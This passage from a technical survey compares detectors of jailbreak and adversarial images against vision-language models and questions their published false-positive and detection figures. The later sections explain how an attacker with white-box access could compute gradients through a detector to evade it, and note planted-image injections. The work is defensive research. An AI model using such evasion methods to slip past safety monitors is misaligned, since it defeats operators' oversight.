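Other researchers have since tested CIDER. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, found that CIDER gave the best protection against three sets of optimised images, though no defence in the comparison worked on every model. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on pictures of encoded text and measured an AUROC of 0.515. These pictures contain no optimised noise, so denoising has nothing to remove. CIDER blocked up to 9% of these inputs, but an attacker who tried every attack in the test could still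 obtain all the harmful behaviours that were obtainable without it.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make a new picture from the VLM's description of the original image, then compares the two pictures with a visual encoder. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a fire hydrant, the new picture will show a fire hydrant and the similarity will be low.

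Fares and colleagues tested the detector on attacks that change a model's captions or its answers to questions about a picture. In one configuration with the open VLM BLIP-2, the average similarity was 0.73 for ordinary images and 0.50 for attacked ones, and the detector classified 91% of images correctly. On LLaVA, accuracy ranged from 73% to 85%, depending on the configuration. They recommend the threshold with the largest difference between the true- and false-positive rates, which gives both kinds of error equal weight. A service where attacks are rare would need a much stricter threshold to limit false positives.

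This approach could fail on jailbreaks, because the answer to a harmful request needn't describe the image. A picture generated from an answer about forging a passport would look unlike the panda photograph that came with the request, but so would a picture generated from a harmless answer to a question unrelated to the photograph. Zhong and colleagues tested MirrorCheck on their jailbreak images and measured an AUROC of 0.83 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.74 on Phi-3. It can therefore detect these jailbreaks to some extent, but less well than its designers found for misleading captions.

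### Answers to altered copies

Attack images are often fragile. A search that finds one specific combination of pixel values may produce an image that stops working after a small rotation or blur, while the same change would leave the subject of an ordinary photograph recognizable.

*JailGuard* uses this difference. The system has 18 ways of altering an input, some for text and some for images, and by default combines three of them. It converts the model's answer to each altered copy into a vector that represents the answer's meaning. It then measures how similar each answer is to all the others, and flags the input if any two answers have sufficiently different patterns of similarity. For instance, if the model complies with five copies and refuses three, the refusals will resemble each other and differ from the rest.

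The researchers collected 11,000 inputs, including 15 types of text and image attack that had succeeded against GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4. JailGuard classified 82.9% of the image inputs correctly. Its accuracy on harmless inputs was above 80%, so the false-positive rate could have been almost 20%. Using four altered copies of each input instead of eight would roughly halve the computation, and it made little difference to accuracy.

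JailGuard depends on the model refusing some of the copies. Xu and colleagues ran it with five models on their pairs of harmful requests and attack images, and the share it flagged varied widely.

| Model that answers the altered copies | Attacks flagged by JailGuard |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 70% |
| Qwen-VL | 78% |
| GPT-4V | 94% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to safety training. JailGuard is least useful for models that rarely refuse, which most need protection, because they also comply with the altered copies and their answers are too similar for it to detect an attack.

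Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, first run a check that needs less computation. Their system makes ten copies of the image by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, then compares the encoder's outputs for the copies with its output for the original. If they are similar enough, the model answers as usual. This check lets through about 95% of ordinary images and adds only about a tenth of a second. When an image fails it, the VLM answers a question about the original and every copy, and a second check compares the answers as JailGuard does. If they disagree, a larger language model reads all the answers and writes a new one from what most of them have in common.

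A false alarm therefore delays the answer instead of causing a refusal. In tests on 1,000 photographs, VALD left caption quality for ordinary images essentially unchanged. One attack reduced the similarity between LLaVA's captions and human-written ones from 0.72 to 0.27, and VALD restored it to 0.72. Processing a suspicious image took up to 23 seconds.

VALD passed 93% to 96% of ordinary images and detected at least 91% of attacks on each of three models, including Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model from 2025. Kadvil and colleagues report 100% precision for every attack, but they calculated it on sets containing only attack images, so no false alarm was possible. If 4% of ordinary images raised false alarms and one image in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 4,000 would be real.

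All three attacks in these tests made the model describe a picture wrongly. Kadvil and colleagues deliberately excluded jailbreaks. Their repair method might not work against jailbreaks, because if the VLM complies with a harmful request for most of the copies, the content those answers share will be harmful too.

Experiments with VALD also include an attack designed to survive cropping. VALD didn't improve the captions at all when it made its copies only by cropping, but blurring or masking restored most of their quality. An attacker can therefore remove at least some of the fragility that these detectors rely on by including the same alterations in the search for an attack image, and a defender can respond with a wider mix of alterations.

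### Harmful content in the request

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects harmful subject matter instead of signs of tampering. GPT-4o turned written safety policies into lists of about 40 concepts for each type of harm, such as phishing, tracking pixels and leaked biometric data for privacy violations. CLIP converts the concepts, the image and the user's text into vectors, and the detector measures how strongly the input matches each concept.

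A small network then learns to compress and reconstruct the patterns of matches that harmless inputs produce. The detector flags an input when the network reconstructs its pattern badly, because the input is then unlike the harmless ones used in training. Training the network requires no examples of attacks. The detector also replaces rarely used concepts with new ones derived from the inputs it receives.

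Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on three collections, including FigStep, in which the image carries the harmful content openly, mostly as text or as a picture of the subject. Its AUROC was about 0.95 on all three, although a separate experiment in the same paper gives only 0.87 for one of them. JailGuard scored 0.47 and 0.52 on two of the collections, no better than guessing, and 0.80 on the third. JailGuard compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input, but a large readable request survives small alterations, so the model tends to answer every copy in the same way.

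The tests included no optimised perturbations. JailDAM could still flag such an attack if the written request is openly harmful, because it also processes the text. It would be detecting the request, so it would also flag the same request with an ordinary photograph. This may be an advantage for an operator who wants to block harmful requests, but it wouldn't help against a planted image when the user's own question is innocent.

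### The answer itself

Every successful jailbreak ends in a harmful answer, so a detector that reads only the answer can cover optimised, typographic and near-invisible attacks without having to recognise a perturbation. The attacker's pixels can influence the detector only through the words the VLM writes.

A jailbroken VLM sometimes includes a warning in its answer. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls this delayed safety awareness. In one example, an attack image makes a model explain how to build a bomb, and the model ends by warning that homemade bombs are extremely dangerous and illegal.

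Tang and colleagues recorded where safety-related words appeared in answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL to see how common this pattern was. They used a set of harmful requests and an attack that writes the first few words of a compliant answer for the model. The safety-related words clustered at the beginning and end of the answers and were rare in the middle. Under the attack, more of them appeared at the end. They didn't test optimised images, so the evidence that the pattern is common in image jailbreaks is less direct.

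A detector could search for such warnings, but they would often come too late. If the service displays each word as the model writes it, the user will already have the instructions when the warning appears. Harmless answers about medicines or power tools also contain warnings, so a detector that relied on them alone would raise many false alarms.

Tang and colleagues instead try to make the model refuse earlier. After every 16 tokens, their system temporarily adds four learned vectors to the text so far, meant to make the model consider safety. A classifier then reads the model's activations. If it finds signs of harm, the vectors stay in place and the model usually stops and refuses. On ImgJP images, this cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 4% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 97% to 8% on Qwen2-VL. Scores on ordinary questions stayed about the same, while the share that LLaVA refused rose from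 2.3% to 3.7%. When the system checked less often, more harmful answers got through.

This check needs access to the activations, whereas a separate classifier can work from the text alone. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Tang and colleagues used to decide whether each attack had succeeded. Many other researchers use a classifier this way, which makes it hard to say how well classifiers work as detectors. If an operator blocked every answer that Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful, the success rate in these experiments would be zero by definition, because any harmful answer the classifier missed would count as a failed attack.

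To measure the misses, researchers need people or a better classifier to label the answers independently. There is reason to expect some misses, because the smaller classifiers that Schaeffer and colleagues tried often disagreed with the team's own judgement.

Checking the answer also helps less when a third party has planted the image. A classifier trained to recognise bomb-making instructions would not necessarily flag the attacker's link or the email command in Bailey and colleagues' experiments. An operator would need a different check, such as whether the link or command relates to the user's request.

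### Fixed attack images

These detectors are hard to compare because almost every group made its own attack images. Zhong and colleagues ran several detectors on the same images. The table gives each detector's AUROC for jailbreak images and for planted images that slant the model's answers.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, LLaVA-1.6 | Jailbreaks, Phi-3 | Planted images, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
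| JailGuard | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DE-FIVE, frequency score only | 0.87 | not reported | 0.87 |
| DE-FIVE, both scores | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The comparison favors DE-FIVE, because its designers ran the tests and tuned its weight on the results. VLMGuard, which uses the language model's activations, scored within 0.01 of DE-FIVE on the jailbreak images for both models. The test with planted images used only 25 ordinary images, far too few to measure rare false alarms.

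Still, the frequency score separates these attack images from photographs about as well as JailGuard, which runs the VLM several times. The score uses only two measurements of the pixels and needs no training or access to the model, so Qi and colleagues' attack clearly leaves a trace in the image.

The attack's search rewarded images only for producing harmful answers, not for keeping the frequency score normal. Researchers therefore can't use these images to measure how much of the attack's effect would remain if the attacker had to do both. They have to optimize new images against the model and the detector together, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues and Fares and colleagues did for their own detectors.

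## Detection experiments on the model's activations

An image perturbation can be too faint for a person to notice, but it must change a VLM's activations to jailbreak it. The model chooses each word of its answer from these activations, so it would still refuse if they stayed the same. Several detectors therefore look for the attack in the activations, but the changes it causes may look no different from those that ordinary pictures cause.

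Activations also reflect other properties of the input, such as the topic of the written request and the style of the source dataset. A detector can score well on a test by relying on either of these instead of the perturbation.

### Interrupting harmful states

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, use activations to stop harmful answers without raising an alarm. The developer trains the model further on harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, the training pushes the model's activations h′ away from the activations h of the original model. On harmless text, it keeps the two close together. In simplified form, the training minimises

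max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text.

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A model trained this way tends to switch to a refusal or nonsense when it starts to write a harmful answer.

Zou and colleagues also tested circuit breakers on images. They attacked the open VLM LLaVA-NeXT with perturbations of up to 32/255. Circuit breakers cut the share of harmful requests it answered by more than 80%, with almost no loss on ordinary benchmarks. Rando and colleagues later saw a similar drop on Chameleon. In other evaluations since then, stronger or differently designed attacks have still gotten harmful answers from models with circuit breakers.

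The early results suggested that harmful processing produces a recognisable pattern in the model's activations. If so, a detector could look for that pattern without changing the model.

### A direction, a refusal or an attention pattern

NEARSIDE, a detector that Huang, Zhu and colleagues described in 2024, uses a single direction in activation space. Its designers ran a model on attacked and clean images, recorded the activations h, and subtracted the averages:

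d = average h(attacked) − average h(clean).

The detector flags a new input if its score, h · d, exceeds a threshold. The score measures how far the input's activations, h, lie along the direction d. Computing it adds almost nothing to the computation the model already does. If the attacked and clean inputs used to compute d come with the same written requests, the requests' contribution cancels out in the subtraction, and d represents the effect of the image. Huang and colleagues tested NEARSIDE on optimised jailbreak images for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and could tell most of them from clean images. However, d describes the attacks used to compute it, and a new attack may move the activations in another direction.

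HiddenDetect, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, looks for signs of refusal instead. A language model converts the activations in its last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion, U, to the activations hₗ of an earlier layer l, as if the model had to answer from there. It compares the result with a vector r that has a 1 for each token typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and a 0 for every other token:

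Fₗ = cos(U hₗ, r).

The detector's score combines Fₗ over the layers where it differs most between a few harmful and a few harmless examples. A successful jailbreak suppresses the refusal in the answer, so the method works only if activations in earlier layers still tend towards refusal.

How often HiddenDetect catches adversarial images seems to depend on the model. Liang and colleagues ran it with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. It flagged 80% of images made with Qi and colleagues' attack on LLaVA, 70% on CogVLM and only 15% on Qwen2.5-VL. For UMK, an attack that optimises both an image and a text prefix, it flagged 12% on LLaVA, 63% on CogVLM and 0% on Qwen2.5-VL.

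*PIP* (2024) describes a detector that uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. The detector asks the model an irrelevant question, such as whether the image contains a clock, and records the model's attention across the image. A small classifier then labels the pattern as normal or abnormal. The question is always the same, so any differences between patterns must come from the images. The paper reports that PIP caught more than 98% of attacks with a precision above 90%. If half the test images were attacks, that precision would allow a false-positive rate of up to about 11%. The attacks made models misread images, so the result is only weak evidence that PIP would detect jailbreaks.

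### Learning from unlabelled traffic

A detector needs examples of what it is looking for, and an operator may not have any attacks to train it on. VLMGuard, by Du and colleagues (2024), learns from an operator's ordinary traffic, an unlabelled mixture of harmless and malicious inputs. It subtracts the average activations from those of each input and finds the directions v₁ to vₖ along which the inputs vary most. Each input then gets the score

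(1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (h · vⱼ)²,

where σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. VLMGuard provisionally labels inputs with high scores as malicious and trains a classifier on these labels.

This works only if the attacks cause much of the variation. Suppose a share π of inputs are attacks, and their activations are shifted by D standard deviations in some direction. The attacks then raise the variance in that direction by π(1 − π)D² times the variance among harmless inputs. With a shift of 10 standard deviations, attacks that make up 10% of the traffic multiply the variance by ten. If they make up one in 100,000, as in the service described earlier, they raise it by only 0.1%, and the directions with the most variance will reflect something else, such as the difference between screenshots and holiday photographs. An operator with so few attacks would first have to collect a sample in which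 they were more common.

### Learning from harmful requests and harmless inputs

LoD (Learning to Detect), a three-step detector by Liang and colleagues, uses ordinary harmful requests, which are easy to obtain, instead of attack examples.

1. At each layer, a linear classifier learns to estimate the probability pₗ that an input is harmful. The training data are 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, each with a generated picture that matches it.
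2. LoD keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate and lists their probabilities for each input.
3. A small network called an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct the lists that come from 320 harmless inputs. The score of a new input is the reconstruction error Σₗ (p̂ₗ − pₗ)², where p̂ₗ is the reconstructed value.

An attacked input usually gets probabilities between those of harmless inputs and those of openly harmful ones. Liang and colleagues infer that the attack changes the model's output but leaves traces of the harmful request in earlier layers. The autoencoder was not trained on such patterns, so it reconstructs them badly.

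The detector needs both the probabilities and the autoencoder. When the researchers gave the autoencoder the raw activations instead, its average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48 on the three models, worse than guessing. When they kept the probabilities but replaced the autoencoder with a simple threshold for each layer, the average was between 0.71 and 0.88.

On LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM, the full system flagged every image from Qi and colleagues' attack and from UMK at a false-positive rate of 1%. JailGuard, which compares the model's answers to altered copies of the input, flagged between 2% and 44% at the same false-positive rate. The test had only 400 harmless inputs, so 1% means four false alarms.

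All 400 also came from one benchmark, SEED-Bench. With harmless questions from another, MM-Vet2, LoD's AUROC on the optimised attacks fell from 1.00 to between 0.97 and 1.00. False alarms could increase by much more than this suggests. Liang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA, but the average harmless question from MM-Vet2 had an error of 0.107. No question had an error above 0.75, so at least 5% of them must have exceeded the threshold to produce that average, and the true share is probably much higher. The same calculation gives minimums of 7% for Qwen2.5-VL and 8% for CogVLM.

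This is a common problem for detectors that learn only what harmless inputs look like, because they flag anything unfamiliar. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* demonstrates it on JailDAM, Nian and colleagues' detector, which also uses an autoencoder. JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.91 when the harmless test questions came from the collection it had learned from. When the test added medical images and plain text instructions, the AUROC fell to 0.71 and precision fell from 95% to 57%. JailDAM treats a higher reconstruction error as a sign of an attack, but the average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical images.

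### Comparing distances to harmless and malicious examples

The same paper proposes representational contrastive scoring (RCS), which measures whether an input is closer to known malicious examples than to harmless ones. The first step is to choose a layer whose activations clearly separate harmless questions from nearly identical harmful ones. In one pair, the harmless question is how to snipe the best deals on the shopping site Shopee, and the harmful one is how to snipe someone there. On LLaVA, the layers that best separated such pairs were 14 to 16 of 32.

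A small network then compresses the activations at the chosen layer, 4,096 numbers on LLaVA, to 256. In one version of RCS, the score is

distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example − distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example.

An attack that lies 0.9 from the harmless examples by this measure and 0.4 from the malicious ones would score 0.5, and the detector would flag it. An unfamiliar medical image might lie 1.1 from the harmless examples and 1.2 from the malicious ones, giving it an RCS score of −0.1. A detector that used only the distance from the harmless examples would rate this image as more suspicious than the attack. Another version of RCS replaces the nearest-neighbour distances with a statistical distance from each dataset's average, which gives less weight to directions in which that dataset varies a lot.

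RCS was trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs. Its evaluation was harder than most because almost all the test inputs came from other collections and included a type of attack absent from the training data. On LLaVA at layer 16, the AUROC was 0.977 for the nearest-neighbour version and 0.986 for the other version. At RCS's own thresholds, these versions wrongly flagged 10% and 15% of harmless inputs, respectively. On Qwen2.5-VL, they wrongly flagged between 18% and 25%, depending on the layer and version.

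Of the 900 malicious test inputs, 200 used optimised images from Qi and colleagues' attack. The paper gives no separate score for them, but the overall AUROC sets a lower limit. It is the average of the AUROCs for the different attacks, weighted by their numbers. Even if the detector ranked the other 700 perfectly, an overall value of 0.986 requires at least

(0.986 − 700/900) / (200/900) ≈ 0.94

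on the optimised images. So RCS did notice these inputs, although the test does not show what in them it noticed.

SALLIE, the detector of Azov and colleagues, skips the learned compression. Its score is the share of malicious inputs among the k most similar stored examples, averaged over several layers:

score = (1 / number of layers) × Σₗ (malicious neighbours at layer l / k).

With k = 5, an input with 5, 4 and 3 malicious neighbours across the three layers scores 12/15, or 0.8. The stored examples are about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs, with both text and images, and the malicious ones include jailbreaks and prompt injections. The operator has to choose k, the layers and the threshold, and these choices matter a great deal.

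### Do jailbreaks have a state of their own?

These detectors assume that a jailbroken model differs internally from one answering a harmless question. Wei, Li and colleagues examined this assumption in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (March 2026). They gave three VLMs openly harmful requests with images and grouped the inputs by whether the model refused or answered. They then compared the activations at the last input position with those for harmless inputs.

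The activations for harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and successful jailbreaks occupied separate regions. On LLaVA-1.5, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the next separated refusals from jailbreaks. Linear classifiers sorted inputs into the three groups almost perfectly from the middle layers onward. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse.

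They also measured how far an image pushes the model towards a jailbreak. Let d be the direction from the average refused input to the average jailbroken one, scaled to length 1. The shift is

s = [h(text and image) − h(text alone)] · d.

As a share of the image's total effect, s was larger for jailbroken inputs than for refused ones and close to zero for harmless ones. The same was true for the study's one gradient-based attack, a version of HADES, although the researchers had computed d from the HADES dataset. An operator could use s as a detection score but would have to run the model again without the image. Wei and colleagues instead subtract s × d from the activations, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

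The separation between refused and jailbroken inputs may be partly an artefact of the two groups containing different inputs. If a model tends to refuse questions about bombs and answer questions about fraud, a classifier could separate the groups by topic. This problem affects the measurement of s less, because s compares the same text with and without the image.

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, plotted activations for safe and unsafe instructions. The two groups were clearly separate when a model received only text but overlapped heavily when it also received an image. Wei and colleagues attribute such results to test data in which the text sounds innocent and only the image reveals the harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset Guo and colleagues used also pairs safe images with openly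 harmful instructions.

A more likely reason is that Guo and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over all the text and image tokens. An image can add hundreds of tokens, most of them unrelated to the harm. In the RCS experiments at layer 16 of LLaVA, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour version fell from 0.98 with only the last position to 0.91 with the average of the last five positions and 0.73 with the average of all of them.

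The labels are also uncertain, because whether a response counts as "refused" or "jailbroken" depends partly on how it is judged. Guo and colleagues compared two common methods, a search for refusal phrases and the classifier Llama Guard, and found that they agreed about as often as they would by chance.

### One test for several detectors

Azov and colleagues ran SALLIE, RCS, HiddenDetect, JailGuard and several other detectors on the same inputs. The visual part of their test had 460 harmless questions about images and 646 attacks, none of them optimised perturbations. The attacks were 200 typographic jailbreaks from FigStep, 306 prompt injections from VPI-Bench, which targets agents that operate a computer, and 140 injections from the Astra collection, which the researchers drew as text on a plain background.

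They summarise each detector with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP the number of harmless inputs flagged and FN the number of attacks missed. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags no attacks. The RCS figures in the table are averages over three training runs.

| Detector | Model it ran on | Visual F1 | Typographic jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
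|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.11 | 100% | 91% | 0% |
| JailGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| RCS | Gemma 3 | 0.83 | 0% | 15% | 34% |
| RCS | Phi-3.5 | 0.97 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| SALLIE | Gemma 3 | 0.83 | 24% | 32% | 0% |
| SALLIE | Phi-3.5 | 0.96 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini as a judge | none | 0.85 | 33% | 23% | 0.2% |

F1 is hard to interpret here because more than half the inputs were attacks. A detector that flagged every input would score 0.74, which is higher than JailGuard's score. RCS and SALLIE have the same F1 on Gemma 3, even though RCS flagged a third of the harmless inputs and SALLIE flagged none.

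The comparison isn't quite even, because HiddenDetect and JailGuard ran on different models from the others and JailGuard used its designers' default thresholds. For HiddenDetect, RCS and SALLIE, Azov and colleagues set thresholds that allowed at most 0.1% false positives on a separate validation set. This is a far stricter limit than most published tests use, and it partly explains why HiddenDetect caught so little. They also wrongly describe HiddenDetect as measuring distance from harmless examples, but they used the public code.

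The 0.1% limit on false positives did not hold on new images, where the rate reached 11% for SALLIE and 34% for RCS. All 1,000 harmless images in the validation set came from one collection, while the test used several others. SALLIE's false-positive rate on Phi-3.5 ranged from 5% on one of these to 37% on another.

On Phi-3.5, SALLIE did worse on new data when more of its settings were tuned for that model. The automatic search chose 11 neighbours at each of eight layers and a threshold of 0.06, so about six malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to trigger an alarm. The validation images presumably had almost no malicious neighbours, so the low threshold looked safe. When the researchers kept settings chosen for several models together and adjusted only the threshold, it rose to 0.68. This version raised no false alarms, missed 16 of the 646 attacks and had an F1 of 0.99.

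The simpler procedure also worked on Gemma 4, which wasn't used to choose the settings. SALLIE raised three false alarms and missed 23 attacks on that model. But it missed 46% of the attacks on Gemma 3 and 77% on the small model SmolVLM2, so an operator can't assume that settings which suit one model will suit another.

The average can also hide a complete failure. On Gemma 3, the fully tuned version of SALLIE caught 99% of the VPI-Bench injections but missed all 140 from Astra. On Phi-3.5, it caught every attack from both. The Astra attacks contained large readable text, so they weren't hard to detect in themselves. With activations averaged over all positions instead of taken from the last one, SALLIE caught 76% of the Astra attacks on Gemma 3, although averaging had badly damaged RCS.

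RCS was unstable in another way, because its compression network starts from random values. On Gemma 3, its F1 for text inputs was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 in three training runs that differed only in those values. With the thresholds it normally sets itself, RCS flagged more than 90% of harmless images on both Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5. The RCS paper also reports large differences between runs and suggests that more training data would reduce them.

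### Which detectors faced optimised perturbations

SALLIE's visual attacks all used readable text, so its results can't show whether reading the model's activations reveals a perturbation that looks harmless. The table lists the evidence on optimised perturbations for each detector. The AUROC for VLMGuard comes from the DE-FIVE paper's comparison of detectors.

| Detector | Optimised perturbations in the test | Result |
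|---|---|---|
| NEARSIDE | Jailbreaks on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 | Told most attacked images from clean ones |
| PIP | Attacks that make a model misread a picture | Flagged more than 98%, with precision above 90% |
| VLMGuard | Jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3 | AUROC of about 0.95 |
| HiddenDetect | Two jailbreak attacks on three models | Flagged 0% to 80% at a false-positive rate of 1% |
| RCS | 200 of 900 malicious inputs | No separate score; AUROC of at least 0.94 for the better version on LLaVA |
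| LoD | Two jailbreak attacks on three models | Flagged 100% at a false-positive rate of 1%; AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 with a second set of harmless questions |
| SALLIE | None | Not tested |

LoD has the best results on jailbreaks, without training on any attacks. Its results are not strong enough for the service in the earlier example, which needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. No test in the table had enough harmless inputs to measure a rate that low. The attackers also computed their images only to change the model's answer, not to evade these detectors.

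### Perturbation, request or dataset?

A simple experiment would show whether a detector responds to the perturbation or to the request. The experimenter would make an attacked copy of each photograph in a set and pair both versions with the same harmful and harmless questions. A detector that responds to the perturbation will flag the attacked copies regardless of the question, while one that responds to the request will flag the harmful questions even when the photograph is clean.

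LoD would probably flag the harmful questions. Its layer classifiers learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and in the tests every attack came with a harmful request, while the comparison inputs were ordinary questions. Liang and colleagues say a high reconstruction error can indicate either an attack or an unsafe input. As with JailDAM, flagging them is no disadvantage for an operator who wants to stop misuse by customers.

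If the written request is plainly harmful, the operator may not need the VLM's activations to detect it. Guo and colleagues propose giving the text, and optionally a caption of the image, to a separate language model that decides whether the request is harmful. Reading activations has a clearer advantage when the harm comes from the text and image together, as in FigStep, where the written prompt only asks the model to fill in a list.

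A detector with access to the model's activations can pick up differences in the written prompts, so its success may not depend on the images. Azov and colleagues tested EEG-Defender, which processes only text, and it flagged all 200 FigStep attacks and 91% of the visual injections, compared with 53% of the harmless inputs. The attacks' written prompts evidently differ from ordinary questions about pictures.

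Differences between datasets can be large enough for a detector to score well just by recognising which dataset an input comes from. The RCS paper tested a basic detector that measures how far LLaVA's activations lie from those of one harmless dataset. In the evaluation that Nian and colleagues had designed for JailDAM, this detector had an AUROC of 0.994, higher than JailDAM itself, although it had learned nothing about attacks. A plot of the activations showed that it scored well because the harmless dataset and the attack datasets formed separate clusters.

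RCS reduces this problem by using different collections for training and testing, but its compression network is also trained to group inputs from the same dataset and separate those from different datasets. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues suggesting that classifiers of this kind may rely on wording and trigger words. With no training examples of attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, RCS classified only 11% of them correctly. It improved sharply with five to ten examples. This is encouraging for an operator who can collect examples of a new attack, but it suggests that RCS recognises resemblance to known attacks more than harmful intent in general.

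The best evidence that activations reveal the perturbation itself comes from tests in which the question doesn't indicate an attack. PIP uses the same irrelevant question for every image. Du and colleagues also tested VLMGuard on optimised images that a third party plants to slant the model's answers to harmless questions. These results matter most for planted images, because the victim's request is harmless. A detector like LoD might miss an image that makes the model add an attacker's link to its description of a holiday photograph, since neither the question nor most of the answer is harmful.

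## Tests in which the attacker knows the detector

Most of the attack images in the detection experiments came from searches designed only to change a model's answer. In a detector-aware test, which is harder to pass, researchers compute new images against the model and the detector together, then measure how many the detector still flags. Fares and colleagues note that attackers with white-box access have systematically got past earlier defences for image classifiers, including detectors.

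White-box access makes this test especially important. Suppose a detector computes its score s from the model's activations h, which depend on the pixels x. By the chain rule, the effect of one colour value on the score is

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂s/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ).

An attacker who holds the model's weights can already compute ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ, because the search for a jailbreak uses the same gradients. Only ∂s/∂hⱼ depends on the detector, which is usually tiny compared with the model. An attacker who also has the detector can compute this term, and therefore the gradient of the detector's score s with respect to the image.

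Some detectors have no usable gradient. SALLIE's score, for example, changes in jumps because it counts malicious neighbours. This can defeat a simple search, but it doesn't make a detector robust. Rando and colleagues jailbroke Chameleon even though its rounding step also has no usable gradient.

### What the attacker may know

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | The model's weights | Someone who uploads a published attack image |
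| Knows the design | Also a description of the detector, and perhaps its code | Someone who has read the paper and built a copy |
| Holds the detector's weights | Also the exact detector and its threshold | Someone who attacks a service that uses a public detector |

Nearly all published results for image detectors assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Even against such attackers, a detector's performance can vary widely. In *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested NEARSIDE, their single-direction detector, on images computed from different collections of harmful text. On LLaVA, it flagged 88% of the attacks from one collection and 43% from another at the same threshold. A lower threshold would have raised the 43% to 88%, but Huang and colleagues found that threshold using the test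 results. None of these images was designed to avoid detection, so an attacker who tried to would probably do better.

An attacker gains more from knowing the design when the published description covers more of the detector. DE-FIVE's frequency score consists of two fixed formulas, so only the threshold can be kept secret. Azov and colleagues published SALLIE's settings and took its malicious examples from public collections, so an attacker could rebuild most of the detector.

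RCS is less predictable because its results depend on random starting values. Over 20 training runs on LLaVA, the false-positive rate of its nearest-neighbour version had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. An image that evades the attacker's copy of the detector might therefore be caught by the operator's, but it might also evade both, just as jailbreak images often work across closely related VLMs.

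An attacker who learns more about a detector can always ignore the extra information. In a well-run test, the detection rate should therefore stay the same or fall as the attacker's knowledge increases. If it rises, the detector-aware attack was probably too weak or the sample too small.

### What secrecy and randomness can add

Keeping a detector secret takes little effort and forces an attacker to guess. But a service gives away some information each time it answers or refuses a request, and an employee could leak the weights. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding weaknesses. An operator can run a detector-aware test internally with the real weights and treat secrecy as an extra layer of protection.

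Replacing a leaked detector may not help much either. NEARSIDE's direction is an average over 500 pairs of attacked and clean inputs, which reduces random error by a factor of about √500, or 22. A new direction from 500 similar pairs would therefore probably be close to the old one.

Huang and colleagues also found that a direction computed on one VLM could detect attacks on another after being converted with a linear map fitted to harmless inputs. The converted direction classified 64% to 75% of inputs correctly on LLaVA and 78% to 97% on MiniGPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps an operator who has no attack images for a new model, but it also suggests that an outsider could estimate the direction fairly well.

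Randomness might help even if the attacker knows the whole design. The operator changes the detector slightly for each request, so the attacker has to find an image that gets past most of the possible versions. Fares and colleagues built this into MirrorCheck, which generates a picture from the model's caption and compares it with the original image. For each image, the randomised version picks one of several image generators, selects a few visual encoders, and adds noise to the encoders' weights.

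In the test of this version, the attacker knew the captioning model, every generator and encoder, and the detection procedure, but not the random choices. The attacker tried to make the model produce a chosen caption by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and above 98% with seven or more at every noise level. At the highest noise level, accuracy rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten.

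These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that randomness caused the improvement. The test drew encoders from a pool of ten. Drawing three allows 120 combinations, but the version that used all ten, with no randomness in the choice of encoders, performed best. Averaging over many encoders may therefore matter more than choosing them unpredictably.

The sample also had only ten pairs of images and target captions. Even if the detector had caught all ten attacks, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The accuracy doesn't measure how many of the images still produced the attacker's caption.

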